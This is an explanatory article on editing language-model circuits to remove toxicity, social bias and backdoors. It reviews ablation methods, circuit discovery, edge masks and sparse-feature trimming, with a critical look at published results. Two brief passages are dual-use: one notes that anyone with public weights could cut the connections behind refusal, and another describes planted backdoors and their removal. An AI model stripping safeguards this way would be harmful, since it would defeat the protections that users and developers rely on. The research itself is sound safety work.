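# Removing unwanted behaviours from language models by editing their circuits

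## Circuits, ablation and what it means to remove a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to lower the loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually followed. Training on large amounts of internet text produces useful abilities, but also behaviours that developers do not want, such as toxic language, reliance on a spurious cue or an error that recurs in many contexts. Developers usually try to correct these by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Circuit editing is a narrower method. A small part of the network, called a circuit, often accounts for a particular behaviour, and circuit editing cuts, edits or retrains only that part. Whether this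 is better than fine-tuning depends on how much each method damages the model's other behaviours and on whether the unwanted behaviour later returns.

### The transformer as a graph

Most language models are transformers, networks that stack many layers of the same design. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. These components do not hand their results to the next layer one by one. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and each later component takes the whole total as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

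yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁),

where y₀ is the numerical encoding of the input text and yᵢ is the output of the i-th unit fᵢ.

Since the input to fᵢ is a sum, one can treat each term as a separate connection. Every earlier unit is then connected directly to every later one, however many layers lie between them. The units are the nodes of a graph, and each edge represents the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input. A circuit is a subgraph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), this graph representation has become standard in research on finding circuits.

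*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents GPT-2 Small, a model of about 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, as a graph of 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. These nodes form 12,403 pairs. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed each other, which rules out 792 pairs and leaves 11,611 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) splits each head into several nodes and gets about 32,000 edges for the same model. Single neurons inside the MLP blocks can also serve as nodes. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), each with two to four billion parameters, have between 234 and 1,188 components but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

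### Ablation

Ablating a node or an edge means replacing the value it carries with an uninformative one and letting the rest of the model run as before. If the behaviour disappears, the ablated part mattered to it. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation inserts the value the same part took on another input, which researchers often choose to differ from the original in only one respect, such as a year or a name.

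Nothing in training makes zero mean that a component is absent. Suppose that one number in a head's output always lies between 8 and 12, and that later components have adapted to that range. Zero is then an extreme value, and training has not shaped how those components respond to it. Li and colleagues make the same point, noting that a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper on how models compensate for ablated parts, describes zero ablation as typically out of distribution, except in networks trained with layers switched off at random.

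Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured the distortion by separating two ways in which an ablation hurts a model. Deletion removes information that later parts need, while spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information that disrupts them. They searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the particular input, so any extra harm from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the added loss that zero ablation caused, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. On this task,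 then, most of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. Some side effects of a permanent edit may therefore be due to a poor choice of replacement value rather than the choice of what to cut.

Resampling has its own weakness, since it leaves in place whatever is the same across the inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the position of each token. The edge appears indispensable under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation, because position does not vary between the two inputs. Which edges belong to a circuit therefore depends partly on the kind of ablation, even when the network's program is fully known.

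### Finding circuits automatically

Most automatic methods build on activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, then copies values from the corrupted run into the clean one and observes how the output changes. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, does this edge by edge, working back from the output. It ablates an edge and measures how far the remaining subgraph's predictions differ from the full model's. If the difference grows by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The method is greedy, and it is slow because it needs a run of the model for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88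 million edges in a 13-billion-parameter model.

Gradient methods estimate all the patching effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced one such method, edge attribution patching, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It scores each edge by multiplying the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean values by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes with that value. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are rough, and in a small model they explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). The method still recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A later variant averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. When Li and Subramani compared that variant with another recent gradient-type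 method, the component circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components.

A third approach uses training to find the circuit. Every edge gets an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that blends its clean value with its corrupted one. Gradient descent tunes these numbers, called the mask, while the model's weights stay frozen, and a penalty on the remaining edges pushes most of the numbers towards 0. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 at the end gives the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues used this method to find circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model. The circuits used 0.04% of the model's edges and matched the full model on a test of Boolean expressions.

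### Two paths to one output

All three approaches usually look for a small subgraph that reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Removing the behaviour is a different task, as a toy network shows. In this network, an input node feeds two intermediate nodes, P and Q, which both feed an output node. P and Q each send a signal of 1 on inputs that normally trigger the behaviour, and the output node produces the behaviour whenever its incoming signals add up to at least 1.

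| Edges ablated | Signal from P | Signal from Q | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | present |
| P → output | 0 | 1 | present |
| Q → output | 1 | 0 | present |
| P → output and Q → output | 0 | 0 | absent |

The paths through P and Q are each sufficient for the behaviour, so ablating only one of them changes nothing. Stopping the behaviour requires a cut that takes at least one edge from each path, and there are four such cuts of two edges. A sufficient set of edges connects the input to the output, whereas ablating a cut disconnects them, and here neither set can replace the other. If the whole P path is ablated, the behaviour survives through Q. If only the two edges into the output node are kept, which form a cut, the behaviour disappears because no signal reaches P or Q.

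The discovery methods fail on this network in different ways. ACDC first removes P → output, which doesn't change the behaviour, so it discards that edge. Removing Q → output as well then makes the behaviour collapse, so ACDC keeps that edge and returns the Q path as the circuit. If it had tested the edges in the opposite order, it would have returned the P path. Ablating the returned circuit in the full model would leave the behaviour intact. A gradient method scores both edges at zero, because a small drop in one signal leaves the total well above 1 and the output doesn't change. A learned mask keeps one path and drops the other to satisfy the penalty on size, and which one it keeps can depend on its starting values. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an OR gate and prove that, in general, inserting corrupted values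 into a clean run, the usual direction of patching, cannot recover all its edges. Inserting clean values into a corrupted run does recover them, because restoring either P or Q alone brings the behaviour back.

If the output node instead needed both signals (an AND gate), ablating either edge would stop the behaviour, but producing it would require the complete circuit. Removing a behaviour can therefore involve far fewer edges than explaining it, or it can require edges that the explanation left out.

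There is some evidence that real models contain OR gates. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 Small by patching in both directions and used the results to classify the edges. Ablating a single OR edge barely changed the output, and on indirect object identification the OR edges into a node came almost entirely from components with the same function. On all three tasks they tried, ablating circuits found by patching in both directions also hurt the model more than ablating conventional circuits with the same number of edges. But these tasks used short sentence templates in one small model, so it is unclear how many parallel routes support something as diffuse as toxic language. Self-repair is a related complication, since backup components take over once others are ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest thinking of these backups as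 OR gates too.

The usual criteria for a good circuit reflect the same distinction. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which mapped the indirect-object circuit, evaluated its circuit for faithfulness (it performs the task as well as the whole model), completeness (it contains every node the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant nodes). The Q path in the toy network is perfectly faithful and minimal but incomplete. Completeness is the criterion that matters for removing a behaviour, and several later papers test it by ablating the circuit and checking that the model can no longer do the task.

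Even that check needs a control, because ablating enough of any network ruins its performance on every task. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, drawn from outside the circuit. They measure necessity as the model's accuracy after the random ablation minus its accuracy after the circuit ablation, divided by its accuracy when intact. A value near zero means the circuit was no more important than parts picked at random.

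### What counts as removal

Li and colleagues, who proposed cutting edges to make GPT-2 Small less toxic, also gave the task a formal definition. A behaviour is a distribution D over pairs of an input and a label (for a language model, the text that follows) on which the model M has a loss below some threshold K. Write L(M, D) for the average loss of M on D. Removing the behaviour means producing an edited model M′ for which

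- L(M′, D) > K, and
- L(M′, E) ≤ L(M, E) for every behaviour E that is disjoint from D.

Two distributions are disjoint when the total variation distance between them is 1, which means that no input-output pair has positive probability under both. Because the definition concerns pairs and not inputs alone, a civil reply to an abusive prompt is a separate behaviour from an abusive reply to the same prompt, and the edit must preserve the civil reply. A model that answered every abusive prompt with gibberish would satisfy the first condition but fail the second.

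Nobody can check the second condition in full, since it covers every disjoint behaviour. Researchers instead measure loss on a sample of ordinary text, or accuracy on a handful of other tasks, and accept a small increase in loss. The first condition is also hard to test, because the developer's examples of bad behaviour are only a sample from D. Machine unlearning is different, according to Li and colleagues, because it aims to match a model that never saw certain data, and that data can be listed. The literature on removing behaviours still borrows two terms from unlearning. The forget set contains examples of what to remove, and the retain set contains examples of what to keep.

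The two conditions correspond to two standards for judging an edit. Efficacy is how far the unwanted behaviour falls, including on inputs not used to make the edit. Specificity is how little everything else changes. The definition omits a third standard, durability, which is whether the removal holds when users rephrase their prompts and when someone trains the model further. Resistance to further training matters most for models whose weights are public, since anyone can fine-tune them. A relearning test retrains the edited model on part of the forget set and measures how much of the behaviour returns on the rest. If the behaviour returns after training on a few examples that do not contain it in full, the edit probably suppressed the mechanism without destroying it.

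### Fine-tuning as the standard of comparison

To be worth using, a circuit edit has to work better than the alternatives, which are several forms of fine-tuning. The crudest is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training adjusts them to lower the loss. Nothing in the procedure protects the model's other abilities, and the loss has no upper limit, so a run that goes on too long can wreck the model.

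Joint fine-tuning adds the missing protection. It minimises

L(M, retain set) − α · L(M, forget set),

where α sets how heavily forgetting weighs against retention. This is a much fairer opponent, though Li and colleagues see a weakness in it. A retain set drawn from the original training text will contain some instances of the unwanted behaviour, and the first term rewards the model for keeping them. A network with millions of adjustable weights might satisfy both terms by memorising the forget examples and leaving the behaviour intact elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but in their own toxicity experiment joint fine-tuning all but eliminated toxic completions on test prompts.

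Task arithmetic starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model on examples of the unwanted behaviour to strengthen it. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives a task vector, which records how fine-tuning changed them. This vector is then subtracted from the original model, usually after scaling, in the hope that the opposite change will weaken the behaviour. The method needs no retain set, but without one, the only direct way to limit damage is to reduce the size of the step.

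Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the weight change and can be combined with any of the objectives above. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, whereas LoRA with an inner dimension of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA is therefore a useful comparison for circuit-restricted fine-tuning, which also trains few parameters but chooses them by their role in the behaviour. If LoRA does as well with a similar number of parameters, the benefit of circuit-restricted fine-tuning came mainly from making a small change rather than from finding the circuit.

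## Removing a behaviour by cutting a few connections

In targeted edge ablation, the developer searches for a small set of edges whose ablation stops the unwanted behaviour, then runs the model with those edges ablated. The model's weights do not change. Li and colleagues cut 12 of GPT-2 Small's 11,611 edges to make it less toxic. Their paper is titled *Circuit Breaking*, but the method has little in common with the 2024 "circuit breakers" technique, which, according to *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, trains a model to erase "bad" internal representations.

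### The case for a few cuts

The main argument for the method is that a small set of cuts, unlike joint fine-tuning, has almost no capacity to memorise the forget set. Choosing 12 edges out of 11,611 takes only about 133 bits, as much as 17 characters of plain text. If such a small change raises the loss on the toxic examples, it almost certainly works through something they have in common, so it should also affect toxic text that the developer never collected and any toxic passages in the retain set.

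Li and colleagues also argue that ablation preserves the model's structure. Fine-tuning can reorganise a model's computation, so earlier findings about its circuits may no longer apply. Ablation leaves every component unchanged and only reduces the information that some of them receive, which makes new mechanisms unlikely. The argument is weaker for zero ablation because it causes so much spoofing. Cutting edges still disrupts the model less than removing whole components, because an attention head may serve several purposes and a developer can cut its connection to one later component while leaving the rest.

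Grouping the 11,611 edges by receiver shows how fine-grained this choice is. Each layer of GPT-2 Small, numbered here from 1 to 12, has 12 heads and one MLP block.

- A head in layer i can receive the input and the outputs of all components in the i − 1 earlier layers, which gives it 1 + 13(i − 1) incoming edges. Adding this up over the 12 layers gives 870, and with 12 heads per layer the total is 10,440.
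- The MLP block in layer i also receives the outputs of the 12 heads in its own layer, so it has 13i incoming edges. Over 12 layers, these add up to 13 × 78 = 1,014.
- The output node receives the input and all 156 components, which makes 157 edges.

About 82% of all the edges (9,504) connect one attention head to another.

### Training the mask

Testing every set of 12 edges is out of the question, so Li and colleagues train a mask by gradient descent, as Bhaskar and colleagues later did to find circuits. If an edge has the mask value w, its sender's actual output is v and the replacement value is μ, the receiver gets

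w · v + (1 − w) · μ.

At w = 1 the edge is intact, and at w = 0 it is fully ablated. Every w starts at 1, so the search begins with the original model. It then minimises

L(retain set) − α · L(forget set) + λ(t) · R,

where both losses are those of the masked model. The first two terms are the objective of joint fine-tuning, applied to the edges instead of the weights. The third term should keep the number of ablations small. R measures how much the mask ablates, and λ(t) sets the price, which rises as training time t passes. Li and colleagues found that a rising price led the search first to a set of ablations that removed the behaviour and then to a smaller set.

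For GPT-2 they used α = 0.2 with zero ablation, α = 0.15 with mean ablation, and λ(t) = (t − 20)/10,000 for both. The printed formula for R contradicts its purpose, because it defines R as the sum of all the w values, and minimising that sum rewards ablation. As λ grew, the penalty would push the search towards cutting every edge, which is hard to reconcile with a result of only 12 cuts. A footnote in the same paper describes the term as a penalty on large sets of ablations, so the intended formula was probably the sum of (1 − w). The schedule fits that reading, since λ is negative until t = 20 and the term would therefore encourage ablations at first, then penalise them more and more. At t = 120, λ is 0.01, so an edge would stay ablated only if cutting it improved the first two terms by at least 0.01. The released code would show which formula produced the results.

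At the end of training, every edge with w at or below a threshold is cut completely, and all the others return to full strength. This rounding changes the model, so the mask needs testing afterwards. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, an edge that ended at w = 0.6 passes on its full signal again, even though the search result depended on weakening it.

### Results on toxic text

The forget set contained excerpts from posts on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board. Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, had scored the posts above 0.9 out of 1. The retain set was 10,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages. To measure efficacy on new text, Li and colleagues computed the model's loss on toxic text and used a classifier called Detoxify to score the toxicity of its completions of toxic prompts from 0 to 1. They repeated each measurement on a harder subset,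 using toxic sequences on which the original model had a loss below 5 and prompts for which its completion had scored above 0.9. For specificity, they measured loss on ordinary text, both alone and directly after toxic text.

| Model | Toxicity of completions | Same, worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Same, sequences with low original loss | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
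|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.435 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut (zero ablation) | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.486 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut (mean ablation) | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.470 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 13.020 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.827 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 20.980 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

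Twelve cuts lowered the average toxicity of completions by 28% and 84 cuts lowered it by 38%, with almost no harm to performance on ordinary text. The reduction on the worst prompts looks larger, but part of it may be an artefact. If the original model's completions were sampled randomly, as they often are, then some of these prompts were selected because their completions happened to be unusually toxic, and the unedited model would also have scored below 0.944 on a second try. The average over all prompts is therefore a more reliable measure of the effect.

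However, the cuts barely removed the behaviour by the paper's own definition, which requires the loss on toxic text to start below a threshold K and end above it. Twelve cuts raised this loss from 4.954 to 5.027, so the model gave a typical token of toxic text only about 7% less probability than before. On the sequences selected for having an original loss below 5, the average loss after these cuts was still only 4.486. With 84 cuts, the loss on all the toxic text was 4.895, lower than before any cuts, so the edited model predicted this text slightly better than the original did.

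These results are compatible because average loss covers every token of a toxic comment, most of which are ordinary words, whereas a classifier's output can depend on a single slur. The cuts may have made a few offensive words less likely and left the rest of the model's ability to predict toxic text intact. That could still be useful, but it is much less than disabling the behaviour.

The 12-edge mask reduced the toxicity of completions more than task arithmetic did, and it harmed performance on ordinary text less. But task arithmetic raised both losses on toxic text further, to 5.357 and 4.827, so Li and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that the mask beats task arithmetic on every measure.

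Joint fine-tuning is the stronger alternative to cutting edges. It cut the average toxicity of completions to 0.009 and even slightly improved the loss on ordinary text. It did damage only when ordinary text followed toxic text, raising the loss there from 4.617 to 7.402. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from about 101 to about 1,640. Such a model would be of little use for moderating comments or for helping someone who quotes abuse they have received. Cutting 12 edges raised the same loss only to 4.623, which is the best evidence in the paper for this method.

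The flaw also casts doubt on the toxicity score of 0.009, since a toxicity classifier is unlikely to flag gibberish. For example, gradient ascent scored 0.015 even though its loss on ordinary text was 15.287, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

Even so, the comparison does not show that fine-tuning must cause this damage. The retain set contained ordinary web text, so the training objective did little to protect ordinary text that follows abuse. Adding examples of ordinary text after abuse might have prevented much of the damage. The two methods also stopped at very different points. A fairer test would stop fine-tuning when toxicity reached 0.328, the level after 12 cuts, and compare the side effects there. Li and colleagues also did not report a random control, so the table cannot show how much 84 arbitrary cuts would have changed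 the completions.

The cuts worked far better in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons and then tried to remove its ability to recognise one digit, such as 3, using 30 examples of it. They first merged the ten digits into five pairs that shared a label. Without that step, the search could have cut everything leading to the output for 3. Here they used a penalty that adds up √(1 − w) over the edges, which favours all-or-nothing cuts. Half-ablating two edges adds 1.41 to the penalty, while ablating one completely adds 1.

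The resulting mask cut 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new images of the chosen digit fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among the five labels. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. Thirty examples were enough for an edit that generalised. But recognising a digit is a much narrower behaviour than writing toxic text, and each edge in this network was a single weight.

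### Why a cut rarely fits into the weights

Setting a weight to zero in the digit network permanently cuts a connection. Connections in a transformer generally can't be cut this way, because each component receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, not a separate input from each one.

Suppose two components, A and C, write numbers to the same place in the residual stream, and a developer wants to cut the connection from A to a later component, B.

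| | A writes | C writes | B receives | B should receive after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Second input | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

B receives 5 in both cases, so no change to B's weights can turn it into 2 in one case and 4 in the other. The developer could make B ignore this part of the stream, but B would then lose C's contribution as well.

In a real model, the numbers are vectors, and the corresponding edit is a projection that removes from B's input the whole subspace A can write to. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and one head can write to up to 64 of them, so the 12 heads of a single layer can already fill the stream, and every MLP block can write anywhere in it. Projecting out one head's subspace therefore also removes whatever other components have written there. Changing A's weights to silence its output is no better, because this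 cuts A off from every later component, which amounts to ablating the whole node.

Only 13 of the 11,611 edges in GPT-2 Small avoid the problem. Twelve of them connect the input to the first-layer heads, which receive nothing else. The other connects the last MLP block to the output node, the only node that block sends its output to. Li and colleagues point out that connections between pairs of heads do not correspond to particular weights, although they present this as an advantage over methods that prune weights.

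The cut lasts only while the software applies the mask, typically by subtracting one component's contribution from another's input each time the model runs. This can be convenient for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because the company can switch the edit off if something goes wrong. It offers no protection for a model with public weights, since anyone can run the model without the mask. Anyone with the weights could also cut the connections behind a safeguard such as refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) analyses refusal with edge attribution.

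A mask is also specific to one version of a model. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) found that the edges most important for a bias changed noticeably after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text such as the works of Shakespeare. Each update to the weights may therefore require a new search.

### Whether toxicity is concentrated enough to cut

A few cuts can remove a behaviour only if the behaviour depends on a few connections. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) looked for the source of toxic output in five models with one to three billion parameters. They edited whole layers instead of connections, and one of their two methods permanently changes the weights.

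This method starts with pairs of toxic sentences and neutral paraphrases. It selects the layers that influence the certainty of the model's prediction more strongly on the toxic versions. In each selected layer, it takes the average input k to the layer's output matrix W on toxic text, and the difference δ between that average and the average on neutral text. Where the sizes do not match, it first passes δ through W. The edit is

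W_new = W − α · δkᵀ / ‖k‖²,

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator, and α is now the strength of the edit. An input equal to k has its output shifted by −αδ, whereas an input at right angles to k is unaffected. In principle, this leaves neutral text alone. But a toxic sentence and its paraphrase have most of their meaning in common, so their average activations are probably similar, in which case neutral text receives much of the same shift.

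Beniwal and Singh counted the completions that two safety classifiers, PolyGuard and LlamaGuard, flagged as unsafe. The results below are for edits to MLP blocks.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Flagged by PolyGuard | Flagged by LlamaGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% → 24.8% | 0.4% → 0% | 29.91 → 30.65 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10 | 2 | 44.6% → 29.8% | 4.4% → 3.0% | 17.59 → 19.45 |
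| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% → 32.2% | 2.2% → 1.0% | 22.17 → 24.83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% → 38.2% | 2.6% → 2.6% | 18.19 → 35.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% → 0% | 2.2% → 0% | 22.17 → 9,297.41 |

At strengths 2 and 5, most of the toxic output remained. At strength 20, PolyGuard flagged nothing from Llama because its output had become incoherent. Gemma's perplexity rose from 29.9 to 1,744.6 at that strength, and PolyGuard flagged 21 percentage points more of its output than before. The usable range seems narrow, but the rows also differ in model and number of layers, so they do not isolate the effect of strength.

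The selected layers also varied in depth. In TinyLlama they were mostly among the first six, and in Llama-3.2-3B they were layers 19 to 23. Within each model, the method picked attention and MLP layers at similar depths. Editing only the attention layers raised the share of output that PolyGuard flagged by 4.6 percentage points in TinyLlama and 3.6 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Beniwal and Singh draw conflicting conclusions. In their results they describe toxicity as dispersed across components, which makes removal without fine-tuning inherently hard, but in their conclusion they suggest that toxic knowledge is localised. The first description fits their figures better.

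Their second method scales down the output of selected layers while the model runs, without changing the weights. Fully suppressing the chosen MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B raised perplexity on one dataset from 12.96 to 135.37. They present this as an exception that gentler scaling avoids, but one of their gentler variants that adapts the scaling to each layer raised it from 13.56 to 139.30 in the same model. Smaller changes in perplexity are hard to interpret because the unedited Gemma model's perplexity on that dataset ranged from 7.65 to 32.46 across the reported runs.

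None of this rules out removing a behaviour with a small cut. Signals from many layers could still pass through a few shared connections on their way to the output, and an experiment on whole layers would not detect such a bottleneck. The GPT-2 results show little sign of one, however. Cutting 84 connections instead of 12 lowered average toxicity only from 0.328 to 0.280, although the two masks also used different kinds of ablation. Toxicity probably reaches that model's output by many more routes than either mask cut.

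### Later attempts on bias and backdoors

In later work on social bias, Chandna and colleagues used edge attribution to choose which edges to edit. They studied prompts such as "Afghan people are so", which models tended to complete with negative words, and sentences that invite gender stereotypes about professions. They selected the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They then ran each prompt again with the nationality or profession changed, and replaced the selected edges' original values with those from the second run. This method is even less permanent than a fixed mask, because it needs a suitable replacement word for every prompt.

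The results varied widely across models and prompts. For one nationality template, the edit reduced the bias score of Llama-2 by 35.40% and changed performance on two language tests by only 0.01%. The tests measure how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical and identifies the names in a text. In GPT-2 Small, the edit reduced bias by a similar 35.88%, but performance on those tests fell by 22.6% and 20.4%. In GPT-2 Large, the edit increased bias by 8.89% on the template "Afghan people are so" but reduced it by 71.30% when the sentence began with "As expected". Because two extra words changed the effect so much, the edit did not isolate a general mechanism for the bias.

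Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, added the random control that the earlier experiments lacked. They studied models' tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them", and replaced the values on the top 1% of edges.

| Model | Fall in bias score, selected edges | Fall in bias score, random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.24% | 1.62% |
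| GPT-2 Large | 14.76% | 5.69% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.41% | 6.27% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.60% | 9.88% |

In every model, editing the selected edges lowered the score more than editing random ones, so edge attribution did find edges relevant to the bias. But the random edits lowered the score too, so part of any reduction may come from disturbing the model. Both kinds of edit also damaged general language ability. Prama and colleagues therefore treat their edit as a diagnostic test and advise against using it to remove bias.

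The edit reduced bias much less than expected from the attribution scores. In Llama-2, the top 1% of edges accounted for more than 70% of the attributed bias signal, but replacing their values lowered the bias score by only 26.41%. Other routes may have carried the bias after the edit, or the gradient estimates may have been too rough.

Removing a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the model will produce something sensible instead. *GKnow* (2026) ablated neurons linked to gender stereotypes in the language model Olmo. Personal pronouns became less likely, as intended, but unexpected words such as verbs became more likely.

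Backdoors have proved a much easier target. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, and an attacker can plant one by fine-tuning the model. Li and colleagues had already suggested backdoors as a promising application. In *SafeSeek* (2026), removing a circuit that made up 0.42% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% on data unlike the data used to find the circuit, with little reported loss of other abilities. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning had built the backdoor from specialised parts, separate from those the model uses for reasoning and knowledge. The model learns toxicity and social bias from the same pretraining text as grammar and general knowledge, so there is less reason to expect them to have parts of their own.

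## Removing the features a classifier should not use

Ablating a whole attention head or MLP block is often too coarse a way to remove one behaviour, and people can rarely tell what a single neuron does from the text that activates it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed that a person choose which features to ablate from a set of smaller, interpretable units. They tested this on classifiers built from language models and trained on data in which the wanted and unwanted signals always appeared together.

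### Circuits made of readable features

The units come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to break a model's activations into simpler parts. An activation x is the list of numbers that a component outputs at one token. The SAE writes it as

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active that feature is on this token. The term b is the same for every input, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce. Training penalises both large errors and feature activity, so most features have zero activity on any given token. For Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, Marks and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many features as x has numbers. Because there are so many features and so few are active at once, each can specialise in something narrow, such as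 female names.

People find features easier to understand than neurons. When raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100, the features most important for the classifier described below averaged 81.5, and the most important neurons averaged 36.0. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might give different scores. Features also suit zero ablation better than heads do, because zero is the normal value for a feature whose concept is absent from the text.

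To find a circuit, Marks and colleagues replace x in the model with the sum. The error term makes the sum exact, so the output stays the same, but they can now ablate each feature and each error term as a separate node. The effect of a node with value a is the change in the classifier's loss on the correct label when a is set to 0. They estimate this effect as edge attribution patching does, but for nodes instead of edges and with the gradient averaged over ten points between a and 0. They add up the estimates over the tokens of each text, average the totals over the texts, and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in either direction.

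They first tested such circuits on grammar, where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are error nodes, each a whole vector that carries far more information than one neuron. The more relevant result for removing a behaviour is that ablating only a few features destroyed the ability, even with all the error nodes left in place, while doing the same with neurons meant ablating hundreds.

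### The biography experiment

Marks and colleagues call their five-step editing method SHIFT, for sparse human-interpretable feature trimming. They demonstrated it on Bias in Bios, a dataset where the task is to identify a person's profession from their professional biography. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right using gender alone.

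1. Train the classifier. The language model stays frozen, and a linear classifier learns to label each biography from the model's activations, averaged over all tokens.
2. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's answers. It contained 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B.
3. Have a person judge each feature from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The judge marked 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features as irrelevant to profession. One of them responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". A feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse" stayed.
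4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased training set with the ablation in place.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table gives the results from the 2025 version of Marks and colleagues' paper, which added Gemma and a random control. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (professor for a man, nurse for a woman), so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

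| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons ablated, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features ablated, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
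| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
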